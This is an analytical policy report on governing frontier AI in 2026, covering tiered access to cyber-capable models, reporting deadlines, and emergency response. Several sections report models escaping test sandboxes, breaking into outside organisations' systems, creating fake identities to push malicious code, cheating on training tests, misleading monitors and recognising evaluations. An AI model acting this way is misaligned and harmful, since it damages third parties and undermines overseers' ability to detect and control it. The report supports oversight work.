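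In October the company merged Glasswing with a second program and created three tiers. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes who can apply, and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* lists the conditions.

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software | Identity check and a subscription |
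| Red Team | Organizations only | Also authorized attacks that test a system's defenses | Business check, phishing-resistant login, controlled credentials |
| Specialized | A small group of organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids and flight control | Almost anything | Vetting together with the US government |

This is a graded approach that follows permissions. The checks on users get stricter as the limits on the model get looser.

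OpenAI has a similar program, which it was expanding in April to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). In August it introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for more specialized research and testing. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists conditions that include identity checks, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal statements from users. Since September, individual account holders have also needed a physical security key. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and misalignment.

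Security companies can also use OpenAI's models on their customers' behalf. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the approved company does not pass its access on to the customer. More organizations can then benefit without a matching increase in the number of people who control the model.

Vetting users doesn't always keep unvetted people out. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release and were still using it regularly two weeks later, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim that they had got in through a supplier's systems.

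Failures like this become more likely as a program grows. Suppose each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being stolen or misused. With 1,000 accounts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is stolen or misused in a year, and with 5,000 accounts the chance is over 99%. If physical keys and better checks reduced the chance per account to 1 in 10,000, these figures would fall to about 10% and 39%. So a developer with thousands of vetted users still has to monitor what they do and be ready to cut them off.

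### Did the head start make software safer?

Restricted access gives defenders a head start, but software becomes safer only when flaws are fixed. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, CNA reports, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico reports just over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws found. The partners' figures come from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher.

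The public record for open-source software looks worse. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some findings also wasted people's time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities.

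These counts probably miss some repairs, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it. But volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they can't work as fast as the model. In a May update, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly to give them time to write patches. It concluded that checking and repairing flaws, rather than finding them, now limited progress.

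Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. The software industry usually allows up to 90 days before publishing a newly found flaw, which means many partners would still have been working through their first reports. Fable 5's filters gave them more time, as long as the filters worked and no other developer released an equally capable model without similar ones.

Restricting the model was still better than releasing it to everyone in April, when attackers would have had it on the same day as defenders and without strong filters. But a longer head start helps only if people use it to fix flaws. If a model finds 6,000 flaws a month and maintainers fix 300, another month of restricted access adds 5,700 unrepaired flaws to a list that would be useful to any attacker who stole it. In that case, funding maintainers might reduce the danger more than another month of delay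 would.

### Models that only the developer uses

In the narrowest deployment, a company uses a model only internally. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes a November 2026 Axios report that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Their concerns included models that learn to cheat on their training tests and models that give misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

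Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. Developers often test models before their safeguards are finished, and an internal agent may have access to its developer's code and computers.

Several incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that a model can harm people who have never used it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated cybersecurity test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, a setup error at Anthropic's testing partner had given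 Claude internet access when it was supposed to be in a simulation.

OpenAI's barrier failed and Anthropic's case lacked an essential one, so in both cases the models could do things nobody had meant to let them do. A regulator who looked only at the intended scope would have seen a few researchers running tests in a closed environment, and might have concluded that light safety requirements were enough.

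OpenAI's own policy avoids this mistake for models that reach its "Critical" threshold by requiring safeguards during development too. In August the company could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached that threshold in hacking. It paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. In September the company concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

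Reactor owners similarly need a license before they load fuel, because the fuel is dangerous whether or not the plant has sold any electricity.

Developers have a good argument for some freedom in internal research, because they need to run a dangerous model to find out what it can do and whether their safeguards work. Requiring finished safeguards before any testing would make those safeguards harder to build. This argument supports letting researchers switch off a chatbot's filters during a test, but not weakening the barrier around the test.

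### Does the EU AI Act cover internal tests?

The incidents also started a legal dispute. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not apply to models a company is still testing.

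A Commission official read the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but the Act would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. People familiar with the matter suggested in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

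Both sides can cite the Act's text. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing them, as well as from selling them. One of the Act's introductory recitals adds that such models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But recitals are not binding on their own, and the companies could argue that an unreleased model does not meet the Act's definition of a general-purpose model.

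The official's reading would let the Commission act after an escape, but it would do little to prevent one. A developer has to assess the risks of a test before running it. If the Act applies only after a model escapes, a company that runs a careless test breaks no rule as long as the model doesn't escape. Applying Article 55 to development would avoid this problem, although a court might decide that lawmakers need to say more clearly that it applies.

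Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, officials said in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). In October the Commission's AI Office asked them for information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It received their replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law. If it does, it can fine that company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

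### Taking a model back

A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it quickly, even if many people use it. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's filters. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

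Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. It restored access on July 1 with a new filter that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

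Whether or not the order was justified, it showed that a widely used model can be highly recoverable. All users lost access at the same time, and those who came back got the new filter. But withdrawal can't retrieve what people have already copied from the model's answers. It is also expensive, since paying customers lost the model for almost three weeks. A company might hesitate to withdraw a model voluntarily when the evidence of danger is uncertain.

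A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are open, and The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out that the developer is also less able to update the safeguards. Suppose a flaw in a model lets people do $1 million of damage a month. If the developer hosts the model, finds the flaw after three months and fixes it a month later, the damage comes to $4 million. If the weights are open and people keep using the flawed version for three years, it comes to $36 million.

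A user threshold also works badly for open-weight models. People can download and share the weights without registering, so the developer may not know how many users the model has. Annex XIII counts *registered* business users, but 50,000 companies could be running an open model with hardly any of them registered.

### Removing an ability before release

If a developer can't add safeguards later, it has to make the model safe enough beforehand. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. As The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes, the company removed cyberattack material from a middle phase of training, in which the model learned from text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practiced tasks and earned rewards. Moonshot kept the material on general programming.

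This approach has an advantage over filters, which anyone with the weights can modify or remove. Removing safeguards can't unlock a skill the model never learned, although someone with enough data and computing power could still train the model to acquire it.

The precautions had a modest effect. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without them. The previous model scored 33%, according to The Next Web, so removing the material reduced the improvement over that model by only about a sixth. An attacker with a choice of targets might barely notice the difference. If each score were the chance of breaking into a single target, an attacker who tried two independent targets would get into at least one 96% of the time with the released model and 99% with the other version.

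Moonshot aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it argues that open models help more organizations secure their software, including old systems that get little attention. A new open model adds little danger if attackers already have an equally good tool. But the models best at hacking are behind filters and identity checks, so most criminals can't use them freely. An open model should therefore be compared with the best model an attacker can use without restrictions, and it could be better than that model while still being well behind the frontier.

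### When narrow scope is a good reason for lighter duties

Lighter duties are justified for a system with few users when the harm falls mainly on those users and grows with their number. Suppose a clinic tests a text-only assistant with 50 patients. If the assistant injures one user in 100,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the clinic can expect one injury every 2,000 years. It would waste money to require the clinic to have the same yearly audit that a service with 45 million users needs.

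Limited deployment is a poor reason to relax safeguards when one hostile user, or the model itself, could seriously harm outsiders. In that case, safeguards should depend on what the model could do if a barrier failed. A developer testing a hacking model on its own computers could reasonably skip age checks and public reports about user complaints, because it has no public users. It would still need to secure the weights, keep the model behind a tested barrier, monitor what it does, and report any escape.

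An AI system's scope, like a dam's hazard, can change after a regulator has lightened the developer's duties. A software company can turn a read-only assistant into an agent with a single update. Developers that get lighter duties because of narrow scope should therefore have to notify the regulator before they add users or permissions beyond an agreed limit. No such limit would hold for open weights, so developers should assess them before release as if anyone could use them without filters.

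## How fast could AI cause harm, and how much warning would there be?

An AI agent can delete a company's records in seconds, while dependence on a chatbot may take months to cause serious harm. A single time-to-harm for AI would therefore mean little, and it is more useful to estimate one for each way AI could cause harm. In the table, "measured" means that the figure comes from many recorded examples, "cases" means that it comes from a few known events, and "guess" means that nobody has good data.

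| Pathway | Time-to-harm | Detection delay | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error by an agent with access to live systems | Seconds to days (cases) | Seconds to months (cases) | Minutes to stop the agent, hours or days to repair the damage (guess) |
| AI-assisted cyberattack | Minutes to months after the first break-in (measured at the fast end, cases at the slow end) | Typically about 11 days (measured, mostly without AI) | Hours to weeks (cases) |
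| Help toward a biological weapon | Months or years of preparation (guess), then days or weeks after release (cases) | 2 to 10 weeks after release (cases) | Days for existing drugs, up to a year for a new vaccine (cases) |
| Dependence or delusion among users | Weeks to months (cases and a few studies) | Days to years (cases) | About a day to withdraw a model (one case); unknown for the user's recovery |

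### Errors by agents

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The failure was soon obvious, but nobody could have stepped in in time, so the time margin was negative. The hosting company later recovered the data. An agent's time-to-harm depends partly on how the systems it uses are designed. If a host keeps deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, the same command takes two days to do irreversible harm, and the customer has time to undo it.

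Other errors can go unnoticed because they don't disrupt anything people monitor. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on July 18, 2026. Nobody detected it for 72 days. A false tip is harder to notice than a missing database, which stops a business from working, because it looks much like any other tip.

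### Cyberattacks

Security companies have better data on cyberattacks, though they rarely separate out the attacks that used AI. CrowdStrike found that in 2025, criminal hackers who broke into one computer took an average of 29 minutes to reach another, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, found that the median intruder in 2024 went unnoticed for 11 days. The figures come from different sets of attacks, and some of Mandiant's intruders were spies who moved slowly on purpose. Still, a typical attacker can spread through a network long before anyone notices.

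In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks against about 30 organizations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work and at times made several requests a second. After noticing the activity, Anthropic took 10 days to trace the whole operation and banned accounts as it found them, which it could do only because it hosted the model.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026). At that rate, the length would grow nearly sixfold in a year. AISI measures length by the time a human expert would need, so the trend shows that models can do more of an attack on their own, but it doesn't measure how fast they do it.

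ANI's *AI Reasoning Models Expected to Significantly Escalate Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that S&P Global, a financial research company, expects AI-enabled attacks to move too fast for people to stop. Part of the evidence is that Microsoft, which uses AI to look for flaws in its own software, found 1,411 in October 2026, compared with 1,130 in all of 2025. Attackers with similar tools could find some of the same flaws before customers install the fixes.

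Recovering from a cyberattack can take much longer than the attack itself. Britain's prime minister described a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions as "AI-enabled". Some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to the Associated Press's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026).

### Biological weapons

Nobody has measured how much AI would shorten the preparation of a biological weapon, and the best-known attempts took place without it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began trying to make biological weapons around 1990. It failed, turned to the nerve gas sarin, and attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Those five years included several warnings. In 1993 cult members sprayed anthrax from a roof in Tokyo, but the strain was harmless and neighbors complained only about the smell. In June 1994 the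 cult killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto. The police did not raid its headquarters until almost nine months later, after the subway attack.

If AI cut five years of preparation to one, someone would still have a year to notice it. A developer that monitors for dangerous questions might notice first. That is a reason to keep monitoring, because without it the preparation might go unnoticed that year, as Aum's did for most of its five years.

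Once someone releases a disease, detecting it usually depends on doctors. In 2001 an attacker in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax. The first were postmarked September 18, and doctors diagnosed the first case 16 days later, on October 4. The attacker mailed more letters a few days after the diagnosis, and four of the five deaths occurred later in October or in November.

Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. A delay of a few weeks does far more harm when a disease is contagious. Genetic studies suggest that COVID-19 first infected people between mid-October and mid-November 2019, but doctors in Wuhan did not recognize an unusual cluster until late December, about 6 to 10 weeks later. If infections double every five days, one case becomes about 50 in four weeks and about 2,400 in eight.

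Britain authorized its first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Several governments have since adopted a target of 100 days for a new vaccine, but nobody has met it yet. Even in 100 days, a disease that doubles every five days would double 20 times, a roughly millionfold increase if nothing else slows it. Early on, people would have to rely on isolation, masks and other measures that don't need a new product.

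### Dependence and delusion

Harm to chatbot users usually builds up over weeks. In 2025 The New York Times described a Canadian man, Allan Brooks, who spent about 300 hours over 21 days talking to ChatGPT and came to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness could also have led to the heavy use.

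Detection can be quick when a change affects everyone at once. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained within days. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, which took about a day.

A problem that affects a small share of users is harder to see. In October 2025, almost three years after it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI published an estimate that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Nobody knows how many of them would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot. The users may also give little warning, because people generally don't recognize their own delusions.

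Dependence on AI can also hide a loss of skill. A study of four Polish clinics found that doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI, and in 22% during the three months after. The study was not randomized, so something else may have caused the decline. But if AI was the cause, the clinics could have missed the decline for as long as the AI kept working. The researchers noticed it only because they looked at colonoscopies done without AI.

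### Months of preparation, minutes of warning

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange. They had been preparing since June. The time-to-harm was therefore months if measured from the start of their preparation, or minutes if measured from the start of the theft.

| Starting event | Time before the theft | What Binance knew |
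|---|---|---|
| An engineer downloads a tampered tool in June | 4 to 5 months | Detected it and replaced the computer |
| Another engineer downloads malware during a fake job interview in September | 4 to 8 weeks | Its security software missed the malware |
| The hackers take over two developers' computers on October 20 | 9 days | Did not notice |
| The first transfer on October 29 | None | An automatic alert flagged the large transfers |

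Binance caught the first break-in but did not stop the campaign. IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) reports that the hackers had already learned who worked on the company's digital wallets, which helped them choose later targets. The warning was also easy to underrate because Binance's staff had many similar incidents to deal with. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the company blocked 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. The FBI has blamed North Korea for the theft, but North Korea denies responsibility.

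Once the transfers began, the hackers emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes. The last transfer came almost four hours after the first. Security staff suspended withdrawals and froze about $2.85 billion, but the hackers had set up permissions that still worked during the suspension. The staff had to invent a procedure for revoking them while the theft was under way.

The average loss was about $26 million a minute. If Binance had responded in half an hour instead of four hours, and the money had left at a steady rate, it would have lost about $800 million. If the hackers took the largest sums first, a faster response would have saved less. An alert on October 20 would have helped far more, because even a four-hour response would have left more than eight days to spare.

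AI played a limited role. The hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach the developers' computers, according to The Business Times' *Binance says hackers plotted US$6.3 billion heist for months*, but the fake interview and the tampered download would have worked without it. The attack took five months, but the defenders didn't know it was under way, so a regulator who classed this kind of attack as slow would have overestimated the time they had to respond.

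### Loss of control

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. No such catastrophe has happened, so any figure for its speed would be a guess, but the smaller incidents of 2026 provide evidence about detection.

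After OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026). But not every organization that an agent might reach has security staff as capable as a technology company's.

AISI then had its own incident between July 25 and 28, when models it was testing for hacking ability took action against real people and organizations. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol created fake identities and tried to persuade people to approve malicious code. They did not succeed. AISI published a detailed account within a week of discovering the problem, but Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* asks why the institute was running such tests without better live monitoring four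 days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor tests as they ran. By October 1 it could resume most of its work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The response to three or four days of misbehavior took about two months, although stopping the agents took far less time.

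Some delays were much longer. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its models breached a government system there, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. The article's author has a commercial interest in better security, and notifying someone of a breach can take longer than detecting it. But these were tests, run by organizations that knew their models could hack and had records of what the models did. Detecting an agent run by someone else would probably be harder.

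These incidents were all recoverable, but a worse one might not be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If so, the useful time-to-harm ends well before the worst damage, as it does when a dam begins to give way.

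### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitoring model reads an agent's actions, and often the reasoning it writes while planning, and can block an action before it causes harm. This may be the only way to respond to an agent that acts faster than a person can read.

AISI has been testing new models before release for the properties that make monitoring possible. On December 2, 2026, it reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than it had anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) had predicted such a decline in May, partly from interviews with 25 experts. The December results are stronger evidence because they come from tests of actual models.

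UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave well for that reason, so its good behavior is weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that models may understand the company's monitoring better than its researchers believe.

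A small decline in monitoring can greatly increase the chance that an AI agent does serious harm unnoticed. Suppose an agent needs 10 steps to do serious harm, and a monitor has a 30% chance of catching each one. If the chances are independent, the agent completes all 10 unnoticed about 3% of the time. If the chance of catching each step falls to 10%, that rises to about 35%. The real figure could be higher, because a monitor that misreads the first step may misread the others for the same reason.

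Developers also record network traffic and limit what an agent can reach. Those protections don't depend on a model explaining itself, so the findings do not show that monitoring has failed. But any estimate of detection delay for AI goes out of date quickly. Unlike a water-level gauge in a fuel pool, which works as well next year as it does today, a monitor that catches today's agents may miss their successors. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control is already falling behind what the models can do.

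### A medical rule that depends on time

US regulators already treat some medical software more strictly when its users have to act quickly. Under a 2016 law, software that advises doctors and nurses is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that users can independently review the basis for a recommendation, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, reasons that people can't check the basis for a program's advice in an emergency. A program that warns of sepsis, a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, therefore counts as a device. A program that lists treatment options for a chronic illness may be exempt, since the doctor can read the underlying studies before deciding.

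The FDA kept this distinction when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The 2022 version discussed urgency under the condition about the type of advice that software gives. The revision moved it to the condition about independent review, where it fits better, because lack of time matters mainly when it prevents people from checking the advice.

In 2022 the FDA held that a program that gave a single recommendation, instead of a list of options, was a medical device. Under the revision, the agency generally won't enforce the device rules against such a program if only one option makes clinical sense and the program meets the other conditions. It did not extend this leniency to urgent decisions.

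The FDA treats the doctor's review as a credited response only when there is time for it. That is more careful than Boeing's assumption that a trained person will react in seconds. But the FDA doesn't require evidence that doctors use the time to check the recommendation. A doctor with 30 patients to see in a day may accept a plausible recommendation about a slowly progressing disease without reading the basis for it.

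### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Four sets of rules tell AI companies how soon to report serious incidents.

| Rule | In effect | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; for imminent risks, police or another suitable authority |
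| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent risks, a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | National market regulators |
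| EU Code of Practice (general-purpose models) | August 2025, voluntary | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026. It has been delayed because it covers only high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, and the EU has postponed the rules that define and govern those systems.

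The European deadlines depend on the kind of harm, while the two states' shortest deadlines depend on how imminent the harm is, which is close to the time left before it occurs. Imminence is the better basis for a warning because people may still be able to prevent the harm.

As under the Code of Practice, the deadlines in the other three rules start running only when the company discovers the incident or has reason to believe it happened, so the 72 days that nobody noticed the false police tip would not have counted toward any of them. Article 73 also lets a company establish a likely link between its system and the harm before reporting, but the company must then report immediately and may not go past the final deadline.

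California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, and the break-in caused neither. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

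*OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for behavior that could breach other organizations' security. Monitoring would help developers detect such behavior, which a reporting deadline alone cannot do.

### What can a report achieve?

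When a reactor operator calls the county within 15 minutes, the people who answer have a plan and the authority to order an evacuation. California's Office of Emergency Services can review a report about an AI model and pass it to other agencies, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a company switch the model off. The state can seek a fine of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law also relies on fines.

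European authorities can do more. A national regulator that receives an Article 73 report must take appropriate measures within seven days, such as ordering the company to withdraw or recall its system. The Commission can restrict or recall a general-purpose model. Even so, a company could report a power grid failure after two days and the regulator could act seven days later, and both would meet their deadlines.

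These reporting deadlines are too slow for harm that takes minutes. The Binance theft illustrates the delay, although it wasn't an incident that an AI developer had to report. A report filed 24 hours after the first transfer would have arrived about 20 hours after the last one, and a report filed after 15 days would have arrived about two weeks after it. In an attack that fast, the useful responses are automatic limits, like those that Knight Capital failed to connect, and staff who can act without asking a regulator.

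Reporting an incident can still prevent another. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found the three break-ins by Claude, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for longer. But reporting has limits, since AISI's tests went wrong within a week of the same disclosure.

Warnings can work this way only if they reach other developers and possible victims quickly. California keeps incident reports out of the public record, for understandable reasons of security and trade secrecy. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office can share an urgent report with other agencies sooner, but a company that relied on the summary could wait almost a year to learn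 about a flaw that also affected its own models.

### Emergency plans for AI

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, notes that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal plan governs what should happen when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. Researchers have proposed such plans since at least 2024, when *AI Emergency Preparedness* examined how the US government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control.

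A plan needs someone to decide when an incident has become an emergency. RAND's Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for this, and no agreement on which warning signs matter most. They recommend a shared definition of loss of control, agreed procedures for raising the alarm, regular exercises, and containment measures that developers can use quickly. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours, and that the agency be able to coordinate emergency containment. A 24-hour deadline is still too long for the fastest attacks.

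China has gone further, at least in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Listing them shows that officials take the danger seriously, but local officials would also need to know how to stop an AI agent.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests adapting international organizations' existing procedures to handle incidents that cross borders. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty during a crisis.

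*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the federal agencies for technical standards (NIST), electronic intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), is the most practical US guidance so far. It advises developers to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, to score incidents by severity, and to run drills. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should also have a policy for shutting agents down if a monitor fails or is tampered with. This is sound, because harm from an unmonitored agent could go undetected indefinitely.

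The practices are voluntary, however, and mainly address the organizations that train and test models. TechRadar's author objects that many of the victims in 2026 were not running an AI agent. NIST also plans to update its general guidance on responding to incidents, after workshop participants warned that attacks and agent failures may outpace human responders. NIST has set no deadlines for this work, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

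Exercises have mostly revealed gaps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour RAND exercise that four groups each completed, playing the president's senior security advisers. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading around the world.

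The groups favored very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many participants thought current capabilities would be inadequate. They wanted a plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had neither the plan nor the means to carry it out. The exercise could not test how well such a plan would work because there wasn't one. Its designers also chose the one-week delay, so the exercise provides no evidence of how long it would take to identify the attacker.

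CISA, the cybersecurity agency, ran two exercises with AI companies in 2024 and used them to write an information-sharing guide, published in January 2025. The exercises covered cyberattacks on AI systems, not loss of control over them. None of the broader proposals for handling loss of control appears to have had a full public test.

Some preparations would help whatever the cause. RAND's participants wanted secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, argues for this kind of resilience because damaging AI incidents may persist. A hospital that can work on paper for two days gains two days of time-to-harm, whether a hacker, a faulty AI agent or a storm has shut down its computers.

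Drills could also replace some of the guesses about response time. A developer could start a harmless test agent without telling the staff on duty, then time how long they take to notice it, decide to act, revoke its access and confirm that no copy is still running. At Binance, such a drill might have shown that suspending withdrawals left some permissions active.

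## What would justify lighter safeguards for an AI system?

A developer that times how quickly its staff can shut down a runaway test agent is gathering the kind of evidence the NRC wants before it lets a closed reactor remove its warning sirens. The Palisades plant in Michigan is a good comparison for AI because the NRC gave it this permission and later withdrew it.

The Palisades nuclear plant shut down in May 2022, and the NRC exempted it from formal offsite emergency planning in December 2023. By then its owner, Holtec, had asked for permission to restart it. The NRC's notice of the exemption (2024) said it would end if the reactor no longer counted as permanently shut down. When the NRC approved the restart in July 2025, it canceled this exemption and five others because their "supporting bases" no longer held (*Palisades Energy, LLC; Palisades Nuclear Plant; Exemption*, 2025).

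Restoring the emergency plan took much longer than canceling the exemption. Holtec applied to revise the plan in May 2024, and the plant returned to operating status in August 2025. By then, according to Holtec, its emergency staff had completed a graded exercise with state and local agencies. The plant could receive new fuel only after that. An AI developer can give a model a new tool in an afternoon, so the developer would need stricter safeguards ready beforehand.

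### What could an AI developer show?

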